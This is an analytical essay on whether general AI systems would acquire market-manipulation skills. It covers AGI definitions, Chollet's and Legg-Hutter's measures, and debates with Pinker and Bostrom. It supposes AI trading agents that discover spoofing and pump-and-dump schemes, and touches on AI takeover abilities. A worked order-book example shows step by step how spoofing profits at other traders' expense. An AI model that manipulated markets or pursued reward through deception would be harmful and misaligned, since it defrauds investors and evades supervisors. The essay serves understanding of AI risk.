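# General intelligence and specific harmful skills: would a general AI know how to manipulate the stock market?

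## General learners, inherited abilities and how markets are manipulated

General intelligence is the capacity to learn many kinds of task, including tasks for which neither evolution nor a designer prepared the learner. Humans have more of it than any other animal, and several companies are trying to build machines that have it too, usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Much of the worry about AGI concerns specialised skills that could do harm, such as hacking or fraud, and researchers disagree about whether general intelligence includes such skills. A machine might have them from the start or learn them quickly. It might also need to copy them from people, in which case withholding examples would offer some protection.

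Stock market manipulation is a good test case. Suppose a company has just built a general AI, and a customer connects it to a brokerage account and tells it to make money. Does the AI know how to push share prices around for profit, and if not, where could the skill come from? People aren't born knowing how to manipulate a market, so instinct can't fully explain how humans do it. Copying could explain the skill, since textbooks and court records describe the techniques at length. Researchers can also put trading programs that have never seen a human example into a simulated market and see what strategies they develop.

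### Skills and where they come from

A *general learner* is a system that can acquire skills in many domains, including ones it was not prepared for. A bright school-leaver who can't keep accounts, speak Portuguese or fit a boiler is a general learner because, with time, she could learn any of them. A *skill* is reliable competence at one task, such as parallel parking, however the system acquired it. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the difference with two drivers. Alice has memorised a set of routes, while Beth has learned the map. Alice may well be faster on her own routes, but Beth will do better everywhere else and can also use the map to avoid rush-hour traffic.

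An *inherited ability* is an ability or bias that a system has before it gathers any experience. Animals get theirs from evolution, and machines get theirs from their designers. A newborn baby, for example, grips a finger without practice. The encyclopedia-style entry *General intelligence* contrasts bees and beavers, which build hives and dams by instinct, with a human who looks at both and imagines a gigantic dam with a honeycomb inside. Humans' inherited abilities still help more with some tasks than others. People find walking easier to learn than calculus, although calculus is objectively a much easier problem, and the entry lists outwitting other people among the capacities that evolution gave humans. No one inherits a technique for rigging share prices, but an inherited talent for deception may make such a technique easier to learn. A general AI could in principle lack that talent.

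*Imitation* means acquiring a skill from examples or descriptions of others doing it. A cook who follows a recipe is imitating, even if she has never seen anyone make the dish. *Discovery* means acquiring a skill by trial and error or by reasoning, without such examples. A child who finds out that complaining of a stomach ache on Monday morning gets him a day at home has discovered a form of manipulation that nobody taught him.

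*Disposition* is whether a system uses a skill when it has the chance. A locksmith could open his neighbour's front door but doesn't. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, similarly distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do, which it calls the system's propensities. The distinction affects how to interpret almost any experiment in this area. An AI that declines to manipulate a market may still be able to, and one that tries and bungles it has the disposition but not the skill.

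### Two meanings of "AGI"

Some people use "AGI" for a system that can learn nearly anything, and others for a system that can already do nearly everything. Burnell and colleagues, who include Shane Legg, recount that Legg coined the term in 2001 for the title of a book. They say the book described AGI systems as able both to solve a variety of complex problems and to learn to solve problems they "didn't know about at the time of their creation". Later writers have tended to stress one ability or the other. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, stresses what a system can already do, defining an AGI as one that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The researcher François Chollet stresses learning, and measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills.

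In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort popular definitions of AGI by whether they describe AI that can learn to do tasks or AI that can do them out of the box. They argue that much of the public dispute about AGI stems less from evidence than from terminology. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on four academics who hold that today's AI already fits a reasonable definition of general intelligence. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, answered "Definitely not" when he asked himself in a short FAQ whether ChatGPT is AGI. Byrnes and the four academics could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether today's AI is AGI, so the argument about terminology has some merit.

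The FAQ by Byrnes (2024), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, illustrates what he means by AGI with an AI that is given seed capital, asked to found a company, and does so as skilfully as the most competent human chief executive working remotely. Taken alone, this sounds like a definition by accomplishment. But a commenter under the essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* cites Byrnes for a different emphasis, on an AGI's distinctive ability to start out ignorant of a task and work out how to do it. On that reading, the company-founding AI needn't know any payroll law when it is switched on, but it has to learn what it needs fast enough that the company doesn't suffer. The essay's author accepts the point about figuring things out but objects that Byrnes sets the bar at the level of a genius. Another reader, commenting under the FAQ, doubts that ordinary language models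 are a separate kind of AI and expects steady improvement to turn them into the company-founding kind.

Whether an AGI could manipulate the stock market can depend entirely on how AGI is defined. If an AGI must be able to do anything that any human can do, then it can manipulate markets, because some humans can. If it only has to match a well-educated adult, it may well be unable to, since most well-educated adults don't know how. Neither definition helps predict what a real system would do with a brokerage account.

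It helps to drop the label and separate three claims. The strongest is that a general AI already has the skill of market manipulation when its makers switch it on. A weaker claim is that it could acquire the skill quickly. The weakest is that it could acquire the skill at all, given enough time, data and money to lose. Evidence for the weakest claim doesn't support the other two, though people often treat it as if it did. The second claim also needs a standard for "quickly". One commenter on the essay about AGI definitions proposes comparing an AI with a median human who has had a month of training, which is about the right sort of measure. The distinction matters in practice because an AI that already has the skill is a risk from its first trade, while one that needs months of losing experiments on a live exchange gives the exchange's supervisors months to notice.

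### Learning from text and learning from reward

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers show it a passage of human writing with the continuation hidden, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to make the token the human writer actually used more probable. The error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token, so it is about 2.3 for a probability of 10 per cent and about 0.1 for 90 per cent. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. To predict the text of a court judgment about a rigged share price well, a model has to learn a good deal about how people rig share prices. In the terms used here this is imitation, because the model learns from descriptions of others doing it. A separate test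 is needed to tell whether the model has gained the skill or only the ability to describe it.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It then adjusts itself so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. It tries to maximise the expected value of *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, where each *r* is the reward at one step and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards a little less weight. For a trading agent, the situation might be current prices and its own holdings, the actions might be placing and cancelling orders, and the reward might be the change in the value of its account. Nobody shows the agent examples of good trades, so it has to discover what works by trying actions, including some that look unpromising.

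An agent's reward determines what it learns. Byrnes, in his *Response to Blake Richards*, points out that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learns chess under one reward and would learn suicide chess under another. A trading agent rewarded for profit has no reason to prefer honest to dishonest profit unless its designers write that preference in. But a profitable trick may take several steps that lose money or achieve nothing on their own, and an agent that explores by trial and error can easily miss it.

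Developers of current language models use both methods, usually text first and reinforcement learning afterwards, so it is hard to say where a given skill came from. If such a model learned to manipulate prices while being trained to make a profit, it might have discovered the technique or recalled it from a newspaper story. Programs not trained on text give clearer evidence about whether a learner can discover manipulation on its own.

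### The order book and spoofing

Most exchanges today match buyers and sellers through a *limit order book*, the public list of offers to buy and sell a security at stated prices. A trader who submits a limit order names a quantity and the worst price she will accept. If someone on the other side has already offered an acceptable price, the exchange matches the two orders immediately, at the price of the earlier order. If not, her order waits in the book until someone takes it or she cancels it. The highest waiting offer to buy is the best bid, and the lowest waiting offer to sell is the best ask.

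Traders can see the order book and use it to predict prices. A long queue of buyers and few sellers, for example, suggests that the price is about to rise. *Spoofing* is placing large orders that one intends to cancel, so that other traders misread supply or demand. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual sequence. The spoofer places large false orders on one side of the book and a real order on the other, then cancels the false orders as soon as the real one trades.

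Suppose a spoofer owns 1,000 shares of a company and could sell them immediately at the best bid, $10.00, for $10,000. To get more, she places a real order to sell her shares at $10.06, and then an order to buy 20,000 shares at $9.99 that she does not want filled.

| Price | Side | Shares before | Shares with the spoof order | Shares after she cancels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10.07 | sell | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
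| $10.06 | sell | 0 | 1,000 (hers, real) | 0 |
| $10.05 | sell | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| $10.04 | sell | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| $10.00 | buy | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| $9.99 | buy | 800 | 20,800 (20,000 hers, false) | 800 |

At the start, buyers want 2,800 shares and sellers offer 3,000, which is about even. With the spoof order in place, buyers seem to want 22,800 shares and sellers offer 4,000. An investment fund's program reads the order book and estimates that the price will soon rise, so it buys 2,000 shares for $20,105: 500 at $10.04, 500 at $10.05 and the spoofer's 1,000 at $10.06. The spoofer then cancels her false order. Only the original buyers remain, and if the fund sells to them at $10.00, it gets $20,000 back.

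The fund has lost $105. The spoofer has $10,060, $60 more than an honest sale would have brought her. The other $45 went to the people selling at $10.04 and $10.05, who did nothing wrong and probably didn't know about the spoofing.

The spoofer risked having her false order filled. It stood one cent behind the best bid, so anyone selling would trade first with the 2,000 shares at $10.00 and then with the 800 already waiting at $9.99. But a seller with a very large block could have filled all of those orders and left her owning up to 20,000 shares, at a cost of nearly $200,000. In practice, spoofers keep this exposure short by acting quickly. Wang (2023), in *Combining Agent-Based Simulation and Adversarial Learning to Detect Market Manipulation*, reproduces a British regulator's diagram of trading by a man named Coscia, who placed large spoof orders on both sides of the book and made a real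 purchase and a real sale, all in about six tenths of a second.

Spoofing fails if nobody reads the order book. If the fund ignores the queue and relies on its own estimate that the shares are worth $10.02, it won't pay $10.04 however many buyers appear to be waiting, and the spoofer's shares stay unsold. Wang and colleagues built a simulated market with two kinds of trader. One kind uses recent orders to estimate which prices will find a taker, so spoof orders can fool it, while the other uses only its own valuation and can't be fooled this way. When no one is spoofing, reading the book is generally profitable and helps prices settle near the security's underlying value. With a spoofer present, fewer traders read the book, but enough still do that the market remains vulnerable. Traders could defeat spoofing by all ignoring the book, but they would lose the benefits of reading it.

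The spoofer in this simulated market follows a fixed rule and doesn't learn. Wang and Wellman (2017) describe the rule they gave it in an earlier paper, also titled *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*: keep a large buy order one price step behind the best bid, and move the order whenever the best bid moves. In the vocabulary above, the program's ability is inherited. A person who copies the rule from the paper acquires it by imitation, while an agent that arrived at the rule because its profits went up would have discovered it.

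### Pump and dump, collusion and insider trading

Spoofing is one of several manipulation techniques. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, defines manipulation as deliberate conduct meant to deceive or defraud investors by controlling or artificially moving prices, or deliberate interference with supply and demand. Intent matters a great deal in law, and guidance from the US futures regulator, the CFTC (2013), does not treat good-faith cancellations as spoofing.

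In a *pump and dump*, the manipulator drives a price up and then sells to the traders who followed it. *Avoiding Pump-and-Dump Scams*, published by FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, divides the scheme into three stages. In the set-up, the fraudsters choose a stock, often a cheap one with little public information, and quietly buy a large part of the available shares. In the pump, they push up the price, typically by spreading false good news. In the dump, they quickly sell everything to the people who believed the news. The price then falls and the late buyers lose money. A manipulator can also attempt the pump by buying aggressively, hoping that traders who chase rising prices will join in. Spreading false news requires persuasive writing and a sense of what excites investors, which are very different skills from timing orders in an order book.

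*Collusion* doesn't require a false signal. Suppose two dealers both buy a share at $9.95 and sell it at $10.05, and customers buy and sell 1,000 shares a day, split evenly between them. Each dealer earns 10 cents on 500 shares, or $50 a day. If one of them narrows the gap to 8 cents, all the customers come to him and he earns $80. His rival then has to respond, and competition narrows the gap until it barely covers their costs. The wide gap survives only if each dealer expects that undercutting would start a price war costing him more than the extra $30. Human dealers might agree in person to keep the gap wide. In *algorithmic collusion*, trading or pricing programs reach cartel-like profits without any agreement or communication between them, and customers get worse prices.

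News reports often mention insider trading alongside manipulation, but it is a different offence. *Insider Trading*, a page on the SEC's website for investors, describes it as buying or selling a security on the basis of important non-public information, in breach of a duty or relationship of trust. The standard example is an executive who sells her shares the day before her company announces terrible results. Her information is true, she deceives nobody about supply or demand, and she wants the price to stay where it is until she has finished selling. She needs access to the information but hardly any skill. An AI that trades on a confidential tip therefore gives evidence about its disposition, but not about whether it could move a price.

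## Arguments over whether general intelligence brings specific skills

A general AI might pick up market manipulation as a by-product of learning other things, or it might have to learn it separately. Which is more likely depends largely on how much different skills overlap. If rigging a share price takes much the same thinking as negotiating a merger or planning a military campaign, a machine that can do those things is already close to being able to rig prices. Nobody has a good way to measure this overlap, so people on both sides argue mostly from analogies, definitions and a few formulas.

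### How much skills overlap

People who give general intelligence a central role argue that very different tasks require much of the same underlying mental work, and that humans are better at that work than other primates. Evolution gave bees an instinct for building hives, but it gave humans no instinct for building skyscrapers or discovering special relativity. Humans did both anyway, with brains only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, while chimpanzees did neither. If every human achievement needed its own separate ability, it would be an odd coincidence that one species leads the other primates in all of them.

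Defenders of general intelligence argue that different skills probably have more in common than we realize. An ancient Greek who knew nothing about the brain would think a ship's captain and a blacksmith had unrelated trades. A neuroscientist might tell him that both men arrange small actions into longer plans, which probably relies on the cerebral cortex, and correct their movements as they go, which probably relies on the cerebellum. Defenders argue that we are still partly in the Greek's position, because nobody fully understands how brains learn so many things. We should therefore expect to discover more overlap as we learn more, and should raise our estimates now. This argument is of limited use because it doesn't establish how much to raise them or which pairs of skills overlap.

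The same people use AlphaGo to show what a narrow system lacks. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could only choose among legal Go moves. A prank call to Lee's bedroom at 3 a.m. might have improved its chances the next day, but AlphaGo had no model of telephones or sleep and no way to acquire one. A general AI with the same goal could come up with the idea by learning that a human picks the opposing moves, that tired humans play worse, that a ringing phone wakes people up, and that some internet services can place calls. The plan requires all of these facts, and each comes from a different subject.

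A general AI whose goal is to make money could follow a similar chain. Its account balance depends on the share price, the price depends on other traders' orders, and some of those traders decide what to order by reading the order book. An AI that worked this out would be one step from spoofing. It wouldn't need to have been shown a spoof order, but it would need to learn a lot about other traders.

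People sometimes suggest making AI safe by building one that knows how to do good things but not bad ones. Critics compare this to asking for an AI that can drive blue cars but not red ones. Driving either takes the same steering, braking and judgement, so the designers would have to add something that specifically stops the AI from driving red cars, and if that part broke, the AI could drive them. But the comparison works because the two skills are nearly identical, and some skills don't require general intelligence. A machine can play noughts and crosses without being clever enough to be dangerous. Programs also reached superhuman Go without general intelligence, which many experts had expected to be much harder.

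Defenders of general intelligence accept that some problems will stay out of its reach. For example, a person can pick a long random string, run it through a strong cryptographic hash function (a procedure that is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse) and publish the result. She knows the original string, but a general intelligence that could launch space probes almost certainly couldn't work it out. Defenders also accept that an AI could, at a given moment, be a superhuman engineer and a poor psychologist, because it could know how alloys behave without knowing the important facts about people. Such an AI couldn't run a pump and dump when first switched on, but people disagree about how long it would take to learn.

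### Building the missing skills

Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, argues that an AI could fill such gaps itself. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he describes an AI that uses its skill at improving its own intelligence to give itself whatever other abilities it needs, "including empathy, political acumen, and any other powers stereotypically wanting in computer-like personalities". According to *Superintelligence 8*, a set of online reading group notes on the book, Bostrom names six abilities that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world: improving itself, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. He counts one of these as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, which is far more than an AI would need to rig the price of one company's shares.

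Bostrom also distinguishes a mind's *direct reach*, which is what it can do now, from its *indirect reach*, which is what it could do after building whatever it lacked. He considers minds that surpass humans in speed, in numbers or in quality of thought. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, summarises his view that these minds differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually build the others. A general AI that couldn't yet manipulate a market might still be able to build what it needed to do so.

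An AI that knows little about trading but is good at AI research could write a simulated exchange and fill it with simple traders. It could then train a trading program on profit inside the simulation, keep the version that earns most, and try it on a real exchange with small sums. The program will learn to trick the simulated traders without being shown how, but what it learns will carry over only if they behave like real ones. The AI has to get facts about real traders from outside the simulation, and being good at AI research doesn't supply them.

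Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, disputes that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom points to the dramatic results of the relatively small increase in brain size that separates humans from other apes. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before it and had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to a human as a human does to a mouse, and Davis asks what happens if the comparison is more like an elephant to a mouse. Some readers in the group wondered whether humans owe their power to being better at passing on what they know, rather than to general intelligence.

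### Pinker's gadgets

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, rejects the idea of intelligence as a single all-purpose power. In his 2018 Popular Science essay *We're told to fear robots*, he calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", meaning pieces of mental software that each hold knowledge about how to pursue a goal in a particular domain. People have gadgets for finding food, making friends and charming mates, and computers have others for jobs such as simulating the climate or sorting millions of accounting records. Pinker argues that because these problems require different knowledge, a mind has to learn about the world one domain at a time, by forming explanations and testing them against reality. *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, a later version of the argument, adds that the pace of events in the physical world limits how fast this learning can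 go, since a faster computer can't hurry an experiment that takes a month.

Pinker doesn't discuss share prices in either essay, but his view is easy to apply to them. A person can know how to prove theorems without knowing that a thinly traded mining company's share price is easier to push up than a large bank's, or that a certain fund's program reacts to long queues of buyers. On his view, a general AI would have to learn how to manipulate markets separately, as it learned its other skills.

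Pinker sometimes makes a stronger claim, that general intelligence isn't a coherent idea. He told the Harvard Gazette (2023) that artificial general intelligence is incoherent in the way a "general machine" is. He has also compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength all count as superpowers, but engineers built machines that fly and machines that see X-rays without studying superpower in general.

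The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied with the history of the computer in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. He imagines a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears of a device that does calculations, plays music, writes documents, orders food and lets people talk to friends. The sceptic asks why anyone would expect one machine to do so many unrelated things, and points out how hard each would be on its own. This would have been sound advice to engineers about the century ahead, but it was wrong as an argument that such a machine makes no sense.

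The computer is a good answer to the claim that general intelligence is incoherent, but it doesn't help much with the question of specific skills. A general-purpose computer can run a music player or a payroll system, but only after somebody installs the program. If general intelligence is like that, a general AI could learn to manipulate markets but would be unable to at first.

Some of Pinker's evidence is also out of date. In 2018 he described existing AI systems as idiot savants with little ability to handle problems they weren't set up to solve, such as a captioning program that described an impending plane crash as an aeroplane parked on the tarmac. A commenter on the essay *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* points out that a single language model now has expert or above-average knowledge in many domains at once. Pinker's supporters can answer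 that such a model learned from text that already contained the knowledge of all those domains, so it may hold a very large collection of gadgets. Breadth alone doesn't settle the matter. Good performance in a domain that the training text left out would be better evidence.

Pinker defends IQ tests, and the single factor that explains much of the variation in scores, as a way to compare people. But he thinks they are irrelevant to AI, much as an overall rating of cars doesn't help an engineer understand how engines work. Defenders of general intelligence mostly agree, since they want to explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees rather than the gaps between humans. Similarly, someone trying to build the first aeroplane would ask how birds stay up rather than why some pigeons fly faster than others.

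### If intelligence is a bundle

Pinker's objection is weaker than he suggests if the argument for worrying about AGI doesn't depend on intelligence being a single power. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) defines AGIs as systems at least as cognitively capable as humans, and says this definition is compatible with intelligence being only a set of distinct cognitive skills. Humans are more capable than chickens by any sensible way of adding up the skills, even if some comparisons are vague. Bales then adopts an even weaker standard, under which an AI counts as an AGI if it performs creative, scientific, economic, political and military tasks in a way roughly comparable to humans.

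Goertzel's review essay *Superintelligence* (2015), which shares its title with Bostrom's book, recounts a similar argument by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers thinks it's fine if intelligence turns out to be a grab-bag of interrelated capabilities, as long as developers can keep improving some of the important ones. So a bundle of separate skills that includes AI research may be enough for Bostrom's argument.

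If intelligence is a bundle of separate skills, nobody can infer from an AI's general ability that it can manipulate a market by spoofing. Someone has to test it for that skill. An AI "roughly comparable to humans" on economic tasks could be an excellent accountant and a bad trader, as many people are.

### Intelligence and power

Another objection is that even an extremely intelligent AI would not necessarily be effective in the world. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel used to define intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) now thinks this definition really describes power, since it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Political power comes largely from having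 the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, while Britain, which had many inventors like him, built a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to win through ordinary competition, rather than one AI to outwit everybody.

A commenter replied that thousands of near-identical copies of an AI could cooperate in ways that human geniuses can't. The commenter added that an AI with the right training data could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. The second point seems right in principle, but it partly supports Patel, because the AI would get its feel for people from data about people.

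*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* lists human feats that look impossible, to suggest how much more an AGI could do. Trevor Rainbolt can identify a country from a photograph he sees for a tenth of a second, an FBI negotiator talked two armed bank robbers into surrendering over the phone, and the drug trafficker Joaquín Guzmán kept his empire going from prison. Commenters answered that Rainbolt himself credits deliberate practice, that surrounded robbers have good reasons to surrender, and that Guzmán had money for bribes and a brother running the business. They have a point, because the feats show how far practice and resources can take someone in one narrow field, and a general AI would lack practice at first.

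Market manipulation needs resources too, though modest ones. The spoofer who displayed 20,000 shares at $9.99 needed a broker willing to let her risk nearly $200,000, and a pump and dump needs an audience. An AI with neither would be in Trevithick's position. But a customer who has connected the AI to a funded brokerage account has given it most of what it lacked, so Patel's objection is weaker here than against stories of an AI taking over the world.

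### Chollet's formula

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) separates the ability to learn from skill. Chollet argues that researchers usually measure AI by its skill at particular tasks, even though developers can reach almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Playing chess well is evidence of a general ability to learn in a person, who must have learned the game, but in a program it shows only that somebody wrote or trained it to play chess. Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it started with, what it experienced and how hard it was to generalise.

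Chollet makes this precise with a measure of information. Let *S* be the shortest program that performs a task well enough, and let *H*(*S*) be its length in bits. Let *H*(*S* | *X*) be the length of the shortest program that outputs *S* when given *X*, not counting the length of *X*. This is close to zero if *X* contains everything in *S*, and about as large as *H*(*S*) if *X* is irrelevant. He then defines three quantities, each as a fraction of *H*(*S*).

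- *Priors*, *P*, measure how much of the solution the system has before it starts to practise: *P* = (*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | starting system)) / *H*(*S*). In the terms used here, this is the system's inherited ability at the task.
- *Experience*, *E*, measures the relevant information that practice offers. At each step, Chollet counts only what the new data adds to what the system already has. He sums over the steps and divides by *H*(*S*).
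- *Generalization difficulty*, *GD*, measures how far the real task differs from practice. Let *R* be the shortest program that would have done perfectly in practice. Then *GD* = *H*(*S* | *R*, starting system) / *H*(*S*). (Chollet's wording makes this the fraction that *R* explains, but his formula gives the fraction that *R* leaves unexplained.)

Chollet illustrates the last quantity with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if the number is above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labeled "true". A learner that had stored both points and copied the label of the nearest one would have got it right, though its program would have been longer. The simplest rule that fits past data often leaves out something that matters later.

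The full formula is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ *ω* × *θ* × Σ *p* × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

Here *θ* is the level of skill at which the task counts as solved, and *ω* is the value the measurer places on solving it. The sum runs over every possible course of practice that gets the system to that level, and *p* is the probability of each. Courses that end in failure add nothing to the sum, so a system that succeeds only half the time gets a lower score.

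Suppose three trading programs are equally good at one task, selling shares at a better price by spoofing. The shortest program that does this is 1,000 bits long, which is unrealistically short but keeps the arithmetic simple. Each trading program goes through one course of practice, which is certain to succeed, and *ω* × *θ* is 1.

| | Relevant bits built in | Relevant bits from practice | *P* | *E* | *GD* | Score |
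|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded trader | 800 | 200 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Quick learner | 100 | 900 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Slow learner | 100 | 5,900 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The designers of the hand-coded trader wrote most of the trick into it. It lacks at most 200 of the 1,000 bits at the start, so its generalization difficulty can't exceed 0.2, and its score is 0.1 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.1. The quick learner starts with 100 bits and gets the other 900 from practice, so its score is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.6. The slow learner starts with the same 100 bits but repeatedly fails to learn from what it sees. Chollet counts information as new until the system has learned it, so the slow learner's experience totals 5,900 bits and its score is 0.6 / (0.1 + 5.9) = 0.1.

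On the day all three programs start trading, they take the same amount of money from the same victims, and an exchange's supervisors have equal reason to worry about each of them. They differ once the exchange changes its rules and the old trick stops working. The hand-coded trader probably has to wait for its designers, the slow learner needs another enormous round of practice, and the quick learner is soon taking money again. The supervisors can judge what a program can do today from its skill, but they need to know its intelligence, in Chollet's sense, to judge how soon it will be able to do something else.

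Even a very high score on Chollet's measure wouldn't guarantee that a system would learn manipulation quickly. The score is an average over a range of tasks that the person measuring chooses, and a system can do very well on average while being slow to learn one of them. His formula also counts only information, though he mentions that others may want to include computation, time, energy or risk. For manipulation, risk probably matters most, since a learner that practises on a live exchange loses money and leaves a record of every order it cancels.

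In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), the logician Yuri Gurevich doubts that Chollet's mathematics adds much. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Mathematicians usually ignore this because switching languages changes the length by at most a fixed number of bits, but Chollet divides one length by another, and those extra bits can change the ratio a lot. Gurevich imagines a task whose lengths are 1 and 100 bits in one language, which gives a generalization difficulty of 1/100. In a language that makes both lengths a million bits longer, the ratio becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1, so the same task goes from trivial to nearly as hard as possible. In principle everyone could agree on one language, but no program can calculate the lengths in general, or even approximate them to within a fixed error, so nobody could fill in the table above for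 a real trading system. Gurevich still finds it hard to dispute that efficient skill acquisition is a sign of intelligence, and Chollet presents the formula as a guide for designing tests rather than the one true definition.

### Universal intelligence and the recent disputes

Twelve years before Chollet's paper, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed about 70 definitions into one sentence, which Chollet quotes: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They also turned it into a formula for what they call *universal intelligence*:

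Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could in principle simulate. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent *π* can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. A 10-bit environment has a weight of about one in a thousand.

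Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent does, whereas Chollet measures how little prior knowledge and experience it needs to do well. If designers supplied an agent with excellent strategies, this would lower its score on Chollet's measure but not on Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. A high score on either measure does not imply skill in a particular market. A stock exchange full of competing firms and their programs would take a very long description, so its weight in Legg and Hutter's sum is vanishingly small, and an agent could lose money in every stock market on Earth and still score close to the maximum.

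More recent disputes also concern the difference between having skills and acquiring them. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as their standard for AGI. They divide that standard into ten broad abilities taken from research on human intelligence, such as reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory storage. None of the ten is a profession such as trading, so an AI could get full marks without knowing what an order book is.

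In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that a human being isn't an AGI as people often use the term, because people have basic skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning to make up for it. He imagines a superintelligence as something like a brilliant, eager teenager who goes out into the economy and learns one job after another. An AI of this sort would start work at a brokerage knowing nothing about rigging a share price, but it might be rather good at it by the end of the year if the job gave it a reason to learn.

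A month later Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun said it doesn't, because human minds are highly specialised and only seem general to humans. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Any finite system has to specialise to some degree, he said, but a system such as the brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that they disagreed largely about vocabulary, and that practical efficiency matters as well as theoretical power. A trained person with unlimited pens and paper can carry out any computation, he said, but would be hopelessly slow at most of them.

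Hassabis and LeCun disagreed about more than vocabulary. Hassabis was talking about what a system could learn at all, and LeCun about what it could learn in a reasonable time. A system that could in principle learn a harmful skill might need only an afternoon to do so, or it might need longer than anyone will ever run it.

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) compares six definitions, including reward maximisation and learning efficiency. He asks which is most useful for comparing humans with machines, because he thinks it makes little sense to ask which is true. He favours defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions. A trader may be able to do the first without the second. For example, she may correctly predict that a share will fall but be unable to profit by short selling because nobody will lend her any shares.

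### What is special about markets

Other traders may change their behaviour in response to what a trader does, whereas a bridge doesn't change its behaviour because an engineer has calculated its load. In the earlier spoofing example, the spoofer made $60 because a fund's program read the order book and treated her false order as real. Suppose she doesn't know whether the program reads the book, and that if it doesn't, part of her false order gets filled and she loses $40 getting rid of the shares. If *p* is the probability that the program reads the book, her expected profit is 60*p* − 40(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 0.4. Any competent reasoner can work out the 0.4, but reasoning alone can't reveal *p*, because it depends on somebody else's software.

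The value of *p* also changes. A fund that keeps losing money to false orders will eventually ignore the order book, as some of the traders did in Wang and colleagues' simulated market. A skill may stop working within months, and one that an AI learned from a ten-year-old court judgment may already be familiar to other traders. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried that an AI good at nothing but trading might collect a large share of the world's wealth. Another answered that governments would close the electronic markets long before that and make people buy shares in person on paper. That may be too optimistic about governments, but a manipulator does need other people to trade with, and they can leave the market.

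Forecasting prices and manipulating them also need different information. Traders have already acted on most public news, so prices mostly reflect it, and even a superb reasoner may be able to learn little more from it. Forecasting from public information may therefore be a bit like reversing the hash. A manipulator needs to forecast how other traders will react to something the manipulator does, rather than company profits or interest rates, and can test that forecast by doing it and watching.

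This makes manipulation look closer to ordinary trading skill than one might expect. When a pension fund wants to sell a million shares, its broker uses a program that splits the order into small pieces, because a large sell order would frighten off buyers and push the price down. The program needs a good model of how each order affects other traders. If it can predict which orders would move the price, in order to avoid them, it can also predict which orders to place to move the price deliberately. The comparison with blue and red cars fits this case well. A pump and dump that depends on false rumours is much further from the broker's program, because it requires persuasive writing, which the program never has to do.

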